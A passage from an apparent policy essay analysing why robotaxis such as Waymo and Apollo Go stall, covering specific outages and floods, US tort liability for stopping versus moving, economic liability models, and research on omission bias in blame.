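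The filing doesn't explain why requests surged at 5 pm. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, and unlit signals are harder to see in the dark, but heavier evening traffic could also have contributed.

#### What the count includes

Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events, each at least two minutes long, in the affected area during those 11 hours. That is nearly two per car and at least 53 hours stopped in total. Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted, so the total could be several times higher.

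Over 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest, at most 63, ended in a manual retrieval. Only those retrievals could have counted as vehicle immobilizations under the narrower definition that the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the following April. The number counted would be lower still, because Waymo's retrievals include cars parked out of traffic, which the department doesn't count. If the same blackout happened under the new rules, at least 1,530 of the stops would be missing from the department's reports.

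Waymo objects to using the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. It says some were unrelated to dark signals and happened because of congestion, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle ahead. It also says nobody can be certain, without an expert review of each stop, that the car needed the assistant's help, which the definition of a stoppage event requires.

Both points are reasonable, but the count is still useful. A reviewer could examine a random sample of 200 stops and estimate the share at dark signals to within about 7 percentage points. At ten minutes per stop, that would take about 33 hours. The second point may also support a diagnosis of chosen caution. If a car at a clear intersection didn't need help, it could have gone without asking. If it was stuck behind a truck, the assistant's answer made no difference, and the stop wasn't a stall.

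#### Could the cars have gone sooner?

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. The software could evidently handle dark signals, and many of the waiting cars could probably have gone sooner.

Some stalled cars probably couldn't proceed. Waymo says police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Its software still had trouble with officers' directions almost a year later. In November 2026 the company filed a recall to improve how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. A car may have been right to wait while an officer's hand was raised, but if it stayed there after the officer waved it on, it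 may have failed to understand the gesture.

Waymo attributes the delays to slow responses, which suggests that assistants usually let the cars go once they opened the requests. But the filing doesn't show how long assistants took to decide or how many requests they refused. If they approved 99 percent of requests within ten seconds of opening them, nearly all the harm came from requiring an answer the company couldn't supply in time. If they often had to suggest a path around other traffic, planning was a larger part of the problem.

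#### The confirmation rule and its repair

Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is an unusually direct statement that a company chose to make its cars wait. Asking for confirmation is also sensible on an ordinary day, when the car may have misidentified a working signal as dark.

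Suppose 1 signal in 1,000 has lost power, and the car fails to detect the light on a working signal 1 time in 10,000. When it detects no light, the probability that the power is out is about 91 percent. If the car needs 99 percent to cross without help, it should ask for help. In a blackout that has darkened half the signals in the area, the same observation raises the probability to 99.99 percent, so a car that has been informed of the blackout could cross without help, using the same camera.

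Waymo's update after the blackout gives its cars that knowledge, which also reduces the number of requests. The company has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that staff can respond sooner. On December 20, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of rides.

Neither fix required new sensors, which suggests that the stalls came from caution and operations rather than perception. The update changes both policy and the information the cars receive, but that information was already available on the day, since hundreds of Waymos were crossing thousands of dark signals. Smith suspected that treating each car as independent makes jams harder to clear. The confirmation rule seems to have had a similar weakness if each car had to request confirmation about an outage that the rest of the fleet had already encountered.

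Waymo hasn't published stall rates from before and after the fixes, so nobody outside the company can tell how well they work. Smith wants Waymo to disclose what specifically happened in such incidents, what it still doesn't know, and when and how it made each change. The dates would let a regulator compare outages of similar size before and after a change.

Waymo chose a cautious rule and then lacked the staff to support it during a large outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that remote operations exist to have people available when the system doesn't respond as it should, so companies need backup for a catastrophic failure. More backup would have shortened the waits even if Waymo had kept the rule. No relevant penalty is known to have changed just before the blackout, so the event can't show whether liability influenced the rule.

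### The Wuhan shutdown

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). TechNode (2026) reported several rear-end collisions. The next day, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure".

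At least one of the cars could still move. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

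Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites an unnamed industry insider who said instead that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check, which stopped the cars as a precaution.

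The two explanations are compatible, because a lost connection is an operational failure and Baidu may have decided in advance that its cars should stop when it happens. Waymo says its cars can first find a place to pull over, so stopping in a traffic lane isn't the only option. Either Baidu chose a worse fallback, or its cars couldn't carry out a better one without help. The insider's account is weak evidence, since it is anonymous and presents a breakdown as a precaution.

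Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly on suburban roads with lighter traffic, and by September Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause. The restart doesn't help identify it, because easier roads would reduce several kinds of stall and Baidu may have repaired its servers in the meantime. Failed communications remain the most likely trigger. To find out why the cars stayed in the lanes, an investigator would need the fallback rules Baidu wrote before March 31 and the cars' logs from that night.

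### Flat batteries on July 4, 2026

*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and that several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow. One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

A car with a flat battery can't move, even with a remote assistant's approval. Gridlock may not fully explain why the batteries ran flat. If a car's computers, sensors and air conditioning drew 3 kilowatts, standing still for two hours would use 6 kilowatt-hours, or about 7 percent of a 90-kilowatt-hour battery. Cars that ran flat after waits of that length must have had little charge to begin with, so Waymo should have charged them earlier or kept them away from the crowd. This looks like an operational failure, which Waymo already had a reason to avoid because it loses fares and has to recover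 the car.

The other cars are harder to classify. A robotaxi in a line of traffic that nobody can leave has stalled only if it stays put when the line moves. News reports rarely distinguish stalled cars from blocked ones, and a regulator who counted every stationary robotaxi in a traffic jam as stalled would blame the company for stops caused by the jam.

On the same weekend, at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Cars that stopped at the slightest doubt would probably not have done this, unless they failed to recognize the fireworks as a danger. Waymo's cars can evidently be too hesitant in some situations and not cautious enough in others, so a single stopping threshold can't explain all of their behavior.

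### The November 2026 floods

On the morning of November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded several San Francisco streets. Water came up through manholes near Oak and Cole streets and covered two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A bystander who filmed the car said it was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

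That car could probably have proceeded, but it may have had no good way to know. Cameras and lasers detect the surface of muddy water much better than the ground beneath it. People judge the depth partly by watching how far other cars sink. If the Waymo could see vehicles crossing safely, the video alone can't show whether it stalled because weak planning failed to use that evidence or because the company chose, out of caution, to require more certainty.

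Another rider said he spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay in a Waymo that pulled over more than ten times, and by the end he couldn't reach the company's support staff. The car must have been able to continue after most of those stops, and by pulling over, it may have delayed its passenger without delaying many others. His failure to reach support suggests that operations were overloaded too, but rider support isn't the same as remote assistance, so his experience doesn't prove that the car was waiting for advice.

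The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists a third car, disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. If water had damaged it, the likely mistake was driving into the water, not the stop that followed.

Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused service at about 11 am, some 40 minutes after the car on Oak Street was filmed. It agreed to pause service ahead of the next storm, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). Pausing service prevents stalls in floods, but it doesn't explain why the earlier ones happened.

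#### Did penalties make the cars more hesitant?

The floods seem to test the effect of penalties, because Waymo had recently got into trouble over a car that failed to stop. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars detected water on a road in San Antonio, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into a creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Waymo then recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. If the recall made its cars more likely to stop at water, it might have caused the stall on Oak Street.

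The details of the recall make the link doubtful. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. The road in San Antonio had a 40 mph limit. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits so that cars avoided such roads when flooding was likely. The report doesn't mention making cars stop more readily on slower city streets. But Waymo was still working on a final remedy, which could have changed how its cars respond to water everywhere.

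California's freeway ban had also come only a week before the floods. The company may have responded by making its cars more cautious in general, but the timing is the only evidence for this. November 18 was also exceptionally wet, and cars would stall more in a flood even if the company hadn't changed their settings.

Waymo could test whether the recall and the freeway ban caused the stall on Oak Street by running its March and November software on recordings of the same flooded streets, with the same weather limits. If the November version stopped more often at shallow water, the company should explain when it made the change and why. If the two versions behaved alike, the recall and the ban didn't cause the stall.

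### What would show that liability was the reason

The blackout is the clearest case of deliberate caution among these events, but a company could have required human checks at dark signals for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Waymo had little experience with dark signals at first, so it couldn't know how often its software would misjudge them. Anyone who wanted to avoid hurting people would have asked for a human check, even with complete immunity from liability. A company may also worry about its permits or frightening its riders.

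Within three days of the blackout, Waymo announced that it was loosening the rule. It had gained no protection from lawsuits over crashes at dark signals, but the publicity had made stalls more damaging to the company, which in the model raises b and so raises the stopping threshold. We would therefore expect the quick change if stalls had previously hurt Waymo too little for anyone to revisit the rule. We would also expect it if the engineers had never seen so many requests at once and fixed the problem as soon as they noticed it.

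Documents from before the blackout could distinguish these explanations, especially the original safety analysis for the confirmation rule, any later proposals to relax it, and the staffing plan for a citywide emergency. If an engineer had warned that a large outage would overwhelm the assistants, and a manager had kept the rule because a crash without human confirmation would be harder to defend in court, that would be direct evidence of a liability motive. If the manager had instead refused to pay for more assistants, that would show that the company put a low value on preventing stalls, but not that it feared lawsuits. If nobody had raised the problem, the best explanation would be that the company overlooked it.

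The scores the company uses to compare software versions in simulation would also help. If they include the expected cost of legal claims but give no weight to delays for people outside the car, the bias is built into development, whether or not anyone intended it. Contracts with insurers might show a similar bias, for example by requiring a person to approve certain maneuvers.

Without such documents, a regulator could compare places where penalties changed with places where they didn't. Suppose California starts fining companies for stalls, and one company's stall rate there falls from 10 to 6 per 100,000 miles. If its rate in Phoenix falls from 10 to 9 over the same months with the same software, better software probably explains about 1 of the 4 stalls avoided per 100,000 miles in California, and the fines may explain the other 3. The regulator would then have to check whether the company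 had changed its cars' settings or hired more staff.

Even this would show only that the company responds to fines. Isolating the effect of liability would require a change in who can sue, or for how much, while regulators' penalties stayed the same. The comparison could also miss a real effect. If a company uses the same settings everywhere, a change in one state's law may alter its cars' behavior in every state, leaving no difference between Phoenix and San Francisco.

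## Comparing liability for moving and for stopping

In the United States, state tort law mainly determines who pays when a moving robotaxi hits someone or a stopped one blocks a road. Tort law covers lawsuits over injuries and other private wrongs.

### What a moving car can cost

Most claims over road injuries rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a preliminary paper on the economics of accident law, describes reasonable care in terms of costs and benefits. Drivers must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm they can expect it to prevent, and they pay for the resulting harm if they don't. If only an unreasonably costly precaution would have prevented the crash, the victim recovers nothing.

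For the robotaxi behind the delivery van, stopping is a precaution that costs $200 in delay. If the crash risk is 1 in 5,000, stopping prevents only $40 of expected harm, so proceeding isn't negligent and the company owes nothing even if the car hits someone. If the risk is 1 in 500, stopping prevents $400 of expected harm, so the company must pay if the car proceeds and crashes. A perfectly applied negligence rule would lead the company to use the same stopping threshold as society, a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, even if the company bore almost none of the harm from stalls.

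Real courts are unlikely to be so exact. Jurors see an injured pedestrian but not the drivers who would have had to wait, and they may ignore delay to strangers when they judge whether the car should have stopped. Suppose a stall costs the company $10, proceeding carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of a crash, and juries would wrongly blame the company for a quarter of such crashes. Proceeding then also has an expected cost of $10, and stopping would be cheaper if juries erred more often. Too few robotaxi cases have reached a verdict to show how often juries make this mistake.

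A company can also owe more than the harm it did. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, went through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides. The jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026) reports that Tesla owed about $42.5 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing Tesla's total bill by the compensatory damages would put the model's a, the company's share of crash harm, at about 1.9.

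Many cases settle instead. Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. Changing Lanes calls that payment trivial beside the more than $10 billion General Motors lost on Cruise, and attributes Cruise's collapse mainly to its lack of candor with regulators. If that is right, fear of losing a permit may influence a company's caution more than fear of damages does.

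### Why a stopped car is not a bystander

US tort law distinguishes doing harm from failing to help, so someone who walks past a drowning stranger usually has no duty to throw a rope. If a stalled driverless car were in the same legal position, its company could block roads without being liable to anyone.

But the company put the car in the road. Courts treat a driver who fails to brake as driving badly, not as failing to rescue the pedestrian. People who create a danger must also generally take reasonable care to limit it, even if they did nothing wrong at first. So a company can be negligent if it takes needlessly long to retrieve a car that broke down through no fault of the company's.

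Traffic codes also forbid some stops. Section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits stopping in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or complies with the law. If a driver breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm that law is meant to prevent, California courts presume negligence, though the driver can rebut the presumption.

A robotaxi company would probably rely on the exception for safe operation. A court would then have to decide whether a stop was "necessary" when the road was clear but the software failed to detect that. Courts usually hold beginners to the standard of a competent driver, so weak perception may not be much of an excuse. Smith told Understanding AI that one could judge a robotaxi's stop by whether stopping there was lawful, or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. Taxis often stop where they shouldn't, so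 the second approach could be more lenient.

Standing still can injure someone directly. The Waymo in Scottsdale stayed on the teenager's foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. The Cruise car made the opposite mistake by moving after a collision. Either victim could sue over a physical injury, although any damages for the teenager would be much smaller because the foot wasn't broken. Liability in tort depends less on whether a car was moving than on whether it caused a physical injury or only a delay.

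### Whether an over-cautious design could be defective

Victims can also sue over a product's design. Talley traces modern product liability to *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which New York's highest court let a man sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts later let injured bystanders sue manufacturers too.

In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many other states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Robotaxi companies usually operate their cars instead of selling them, so a court may first have to decide whether product liability applies.

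An over-cautious design could fail these tests if its stops cause injuries. People hurt in a crash like the one on US 101 could argue that a reasonable design would have let the car continue to the next exit. The company could reply that driving on a freeway without approval might have been more dangerous.

Delay would count for little in that argument. Suppose passing the van has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a crash, and stopping behind it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected crash harm is $40 for passing and $20 for stopping, so the company can defend stopping as the safer design. But stopping also causes $200 of delay, which raises its total harm to $220, far more than the harm from passing. Product liability therefore discourages stops that cause more crashes than they prevent, but does little to discourage stops that mainly waste time.

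The closest courtroom test was a class action about ordinary cars, brought on behalf of more than 100,000 class members. Honda drivers alleged that the automatic emergency braking in some CR-Vs and Accords caused dangerously abrupt stops. Honda's lawyer argued that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards, according to *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told* (Varona, 2026).

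The Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reported that the jury rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a California consumer protection claim. The outcome offers little guidance on robotaxis because Honda's customers could bring contract claims, but a driver stuck behind a stalled Waymo has no contract with the company. The case took about eight years to reach a jury.

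### When someone hits the stopped car

In a rear-end collision, courts in many states presume or readily infer that the rear driver was negligent. In October 2025, a car hit a Waymo from behind in San Mateo at traffic lights that weren't working, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA. California drivers must treat such lights as a four-way stop, so the Waymo had good reason to stop and the driver behind would have a weak case against the company.

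The rear driver can still argue that the front driver shares the blame. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Birge v. Charron* (2012) that a jury may assign part of the fault to the front driver. How much the rear driver can recover depends on the state. Suppose a robotaxi brakes for no reason, the driver behind hits it and suffers $50,000 of harm, and a jury finds the rear driver 60 percent at fault. In California or New York, the driver can recover the other 40 percent, or $20,000, from the company. Most states, including Texas, bar recovery when the victim's share of the fault exceeds about 50 percent, so the driver would get nothing there. In Alabama, Maryland and Virginia, even a small share of fault can bar recovery.

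People in a crash between other vehicles that never touch the robotaxi must also show that its stop helped cause the crash. In another report to NHTSA, one SUV hit another in a line of vehicles behind a stopped Waymo, and Waymo later received notice of an allegation that it had contributed to the crash. The people in the truck on US 101 would have a stronger argument, because drivers can be expected to swerve around a car stopped in a freeway lane. Courts usually hold that a foreseeable mistake by another driver doesn't excuse the original wrongdoer. A jury could therefore divide the fault between the Honda's driver and Waymo.

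### When an ambulance arrives late

Blocking a rescuer can also lead to liability. In 1872, Massachusetts' highest court held a railroad liable for a factory fire after its train cut a fire hose. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of US tort law, people can be liable if they negligently prevent others from giving aid they have reason to know is needed.

It is harder to prove that the delay changed the outcome, which usually means showing that it more likely than not did. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40 percent chance of survival if an ambulance arrives promptly and 30 percent if a stalled car delays it. The delay raises the number of deaths from 60 to 70. It causes ten deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 70 is only 1 in 7, so all 70 families would lose in court. If the delay instead cut survival from 90 to 60 percent, 40 patients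 would die, 30 of them because of the delay. Each of the 40 families could then show a 75 percent chance that the delay was responsible, which is enough to meet the standard.

Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in medical malpractice cases. A fine could avoid the problem, because the city would need to prove only that the car had blocked the ambulance. A San Francisco supervisor proposed such fines in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

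### When people only lose time or money

Negligence law usually doesn't compensate people for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to them or damage to their property. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), a delicatessen sued for the income it lost when a building's wall partly collapsed and officials closed the surrounding streets, forcing the shop to shut for five weeks. New York's highest court rejected the claim, partly because a single street closure can cost so many people money that liability would have no clear limit. In 2019 California's Supreme Court similarly denied compensation to businesses that had lost customers because of a large gas leak. A shop that lost an afternoon's sales because stalled robotaxis blocked its street would probably get no compensation either.

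A public nuisance claim seems more promising. Public nuisance is unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and the definition in California's Civil Code includes unlawfully obstructing a street. But private claimants must show a special injury, and the New York court held that the delicatessen's losses were of the same kind as its neighbors'. Delayed drivers would face the same objection.

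A city can sue over a public nuisance without proving a special injury, and can ask a court to order the company to stop causing it. The company could reply that the state had licensed its cars. A permit to carry passengers doesn't allow the company to block intersections, but a California court might refuse to hear a case that interfered with how the Public Utilities Commission regulates the service. A court order would also do less than damages would to make the company pay for past delays.

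Even without these rules, few people would sue. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that didn't move at a green light. If her time was worth $20 an hour, she lost about $17, while the cheapest small claims filing in California costs $30. At the same rate, each rider on the delayed Mission Street bus lost just over $4. A class action could combine such claims, but each would still be for economic loss, which negligence law usually excludes.

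### The lawsuits so far

No lawsuit or settlement over delay caused by a stalled robotaxi appears to have become public. Companies may still have paid for such delays, because small settlements and insurance payments could easily go unreported.

The nearest case concerns where a Waymo stopped. Jenifer Hanki was riding in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a passenger in a stopped Waymo opened a door into her path. The car was in a no-stopping zone, according to Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Damages; Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* reports that she accuses Waymo of negligence and strict product liability, alleging that its warning system failed to alert the passenger. Hanki also says she was thrown into a second Waymo. No court has yet accepted any of this. If she wins, it will be because the stop helped to injure her, so the case won't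 establish a right to compensation for delay.

An earlier suit, which also followed a collision and an injury, involved hesitation by a moving car. In December 2017 a Cruise test car in San Francisco began to change lanes, then returned to its original lane and collided with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson. He sued General Motors, according to The Verge Today's *GM faces lawsuit after crash between motorcyclist and self-driving Chevy Bolt* (2018).

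San Francisco's city attorney also went to court, suing the state Commission after it let Waymo and Cruise expand in August 2023, as IoT World Today's *San Francisco Files Lawsuit to Slow Self-Driving Taxi Rollout* reported. A victory would have made the Commission reconsider the expansion, but it would not have made either company pay for the streets its cars had blocked.

Passengers trapped in a stalled car have a contract with the company, but it may require them to arbitrate rather than sue. Waymo's terms require account holders to arbitrate their claims, according to Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (2026). In *Wilkins v. Cruise* (2026), a California appeals court sent an injured rider's claims to arbitration because the app had given him clear enough notice of the terms, as LCW's *California court enforces online arbitration agreement where app gave users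 clear notice* (2026) explains. Arbitration is usually private, so stranded passengers' claims might never appear in court records.

### What economic models predict

Economists model liability to find rules that give everyone on the road a reason to take the right amount of care. In Talley's model, an automated car's care depends on how much is invested in it before it enters traffic. The software drives flawlessly in the situations it was designed for and erratically in others, and designing it for more situations costs more.

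Talley finds that negligence can lead to efficient levels of care when people and automated cars share the road. So can strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its car causes even if it took reasonable care, as long as compensation is reduced when the victim was also careless. Without that reduction, people take too few precautions. A driver might follow a robotaxi too closely, for example, knowing that its company would pay for any crash.

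*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* adds a lawmaker who chooses how to divide losses and a manufacturer who chooses the quality of the cars' sensors. Better sensors and more careful human driving both make crashes rarer and less severe. The model predicts that people may drive less carefully if they think the roads have become safer, and that a well-designed liability rule can limit this. The paper also draws on an earlier model by Chatterjee and Davis, in which human drivers reacted more slowly and left shorter gaps as automated cars became more common. These drivers would be more likely to hit a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly.

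These models are little help in deciding whether liability causes stalls. Both define harm as crash losses and treat care as something a company buys through better technology. Neither includes the possibility that a company could prevent crashes by making its cars stop sooner, or the delay this would cause.

### Whether strict liability would narrow the gap

Strict liability for crashes could make robotaxis stop more readily, because companies would have to pay even when driving on had been reasonable. Suppose the car can pass the van with a 1 in 5,000 risk of a crash, while stopping has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a crash between two other vehicles. As before, a crash causes $200,000 of harm, and a stall causes $200 of delay and costs the company $10.

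| Rule | Company's cost if the car goes | Company's cost if it stops | Car's choice | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, applied perfectly | $0 | At least $10 | Goes | About 1 in 670 |
| Strict liability only when the car hits someone | $40 | $10 | Stops | 1 in 20,000 |
| Strict liability that also covers crashes caused by its stops | $40 | $110 | Goes | About 1 in 1,800 |
| Strict liability for crashes and delay | $40 | $300 | Goes | About 1 in 670 |

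The best threshold for society is about 1 in 670. Strict liability therefore widens or narrows the gap depending on which harms it covers. If courts already blame companies nearly every time their cars hit someone, the current system is close to the second row, and extending liability to crashes caused by stops would be a large improvement.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a related scheme in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund that compensated people for bodily injuries without requiring them to prove fault. The scheme would resemble the third row if it covered people hurt while swerving around a stalled car, but would be closer to the second row if it required contact with the automated car. Neither version would cover delay.

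The fund's effect also depends on how manufacturers pay into it. If each company's contribution rose with the injuries its own cars caused, the company would have a reason to prevent them. If contributions depended only on miles driven, one more crash would barely change a company's bill, so the fund would have little effect on how readily cars stopped.

Changing Lanes proposes that states go further and grant permits only to companies that accept full liability for incidents while their system is driving. Victims could then claim from one company, which could settle with its suppliers later. Waymo already accepts operational liability for its driving system, according to Changing Lanes, so the change might be small for its cars. The proposal determines who pays for an incident, but a bus rider delayed by 13 minutes could claim only if the law treated the delay as compensable harm.

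Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned in 2012 that strict liability might make smaller companies uninsurable and so protect large ones. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can price a predictable rule more easily than the risk of an enormous jury verdict. That seems plausible for injuries, where insurers have long claims records, but less convincing for delay, because they have little experience of pricing the risk of a blocked street.

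### The case for letting tort law adapt

Reason Foundation's testimony, *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), opposed Missouri bills that would have assigned liability for automated vehicles' defects and negligent driving. The foundation found no evidence that existing rules were inadequate and argued that lawmakers should wait until litigation revealed specific gaps. Dozens of states have authorized automated vehicles while leaving ordinary liability rules in place. The testimony also quotes Smith's advice to distinguish reducing the costs of injury from merely shifting them.

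This argument is strong where stopped cars cause crashes. Juries can already divide fault between a careless driver and the company behind a robotaxi that stopped without good reason, and courts can apply existing design tests to software that stops cars too often. A few such judgments would raise the cost of dangerous stalls without new legislation.

Waiting for litigation works less well for delay, because people with no realistic chance of compensation don't sue. We would expect no cases whether stalls were harmless or wasted millions of hours of the public's time. Courts also have good reasons to keep limiting claims for economic loss. If every driver delayed by a blocked lane had a claim against Waymo, courts would find it hard to deny the same claim against a person whose old car broke down at rush hour. A legislature could write a rule for commercial fleets alone, since a fleet operator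 can change the behavior of thousands of cars at once and spread the cost across millions of rides.

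## Testing whether the public blames action more than inaction

Almost nobody sues a robotaxi company over a blocked street, but the company may also worry about public anger. The claim about unequal blame assumes that people condemn a company more for hitting someone than for doing equal harm by stopping. Psychologists have tested a general version of this assumption since about 1990, mostly with stories about medicine and runaway trains.

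### The first experiments on omission bias

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the pair had published four years earlier. They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. People gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people set limits well below 9, averaging about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

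People's reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when they were told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. This matters for robotaxis because a stopped car usually delays someone other than the pedestrian it might have hit by moving.

The experiment measured a trade-off, so we can use its result in the earlier model. Someone who accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths to avoid 10 flu deaths gives harm from inaction half the weight of harm from action. If a robotaxi company gave stalls half the weight of crashes, its stopping threshold in the van example would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, making its cars twice as cautious as they should be. Omission bias of this size could therefore explain only a modest part of a large gap, such as cars being twenty times too cautious. However, a company that reasoned like the people who accepted no vaccine risk would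 never let its cars move.

The tennis story used earlier to explain omission bias comes from Spranca, Minsk and Baron's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991). They gave 57 students several endings, in which the player either recommends the salad dressing or keeps quiet. Thirty-seven students, or 65 percent, rated silence as less immoral in every comparison, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver gets a fine. Here, 68 percent judged silence less harshly. Students who made a distinction rated the two an average of about 28 points apart on a 100-point scale.

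Part of this difference may reflect beliefs about intent. In a follow-up, the tennis player was about to recommend the dressing when his rival ordered it unprompted, so it was clear that he would have acted if necessary. Of the 35 people who saw the intentions as equal in this story or a similar version of the witness story, only 12 judged the action more harshly in at least one story. The follow-up also changed the question and some other details, so intent may not explain the whole drop.

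In another experiment, 48 people rated medical decisions. An infection had a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this had a 15 percent chance of causing the same damage. People preferred the riskier option of doing nothing in 13 percent of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, people preferred the riskier treatment in only 2 percent. Omission bias affected some choices, but most people chose the less risky option.

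### How well the finding has held up

In the 1991 study, students saw the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the study with 313 Americans who each read only one ending per story. Participants still rated harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. This means the average reader of the action version judged more harshly than about two thirds of those who read the inaction version. Participants also saw the actions as more intentional and awarded their victims more compensation.

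*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and estimated an average bias against action of 0.45 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies finding the bias were more likely to be published. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. The stronger effect is the relevant one for robotaxi companies because they have to anticipate the public's judgments.

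In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned whether the vaccine studies showed a bias. According to Jamison and colleagues' summary of the criticism, people may hold fixed beliefs about risking a child's life, and many find it hard to compare small probabilities. Neither objection applies to the tennis story, which involves a stomach ache and doesn't require comparing probabilities. But both weaken the estimate that people give inaction half the weight of action, because that estimate comes from a vaccine study.

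### Blame for a car that swerves and a car that doesn't

In one study from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), 779 Americans read about cars that killed a pedestrian. In one story the car swerved into the pedestrian when it should have gone straight, and in the other it went straight when it should have swerved. Participants rated, out of 100, how much the car or its manufacturer was to blame for the death and had caused it. A fully driverless car scored 80.6 for swerving and 75.6 for failing to swerve. The difference is in the direction expected from omission bias, but it is small and the margins of error overlap.

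Even this small difference disappeared in a harder case, in which another 973 people read about cars that killed five pedestrians when they could have killed one. The driverless car scored 32.4 when it swerved into the five and 35.5 when it stayed on course.

Awad and colleagues found a much larger difference when a person and a machine shared the driving. When a backup machine wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian, people gave it a blame score of 83.9. When the human driver made the mistake and the machine failed to correct it, the machine's score was only 53.5. People rated the same failure at 68.5 when the main driver was another machine, so much of the drop came from having a human to blame.

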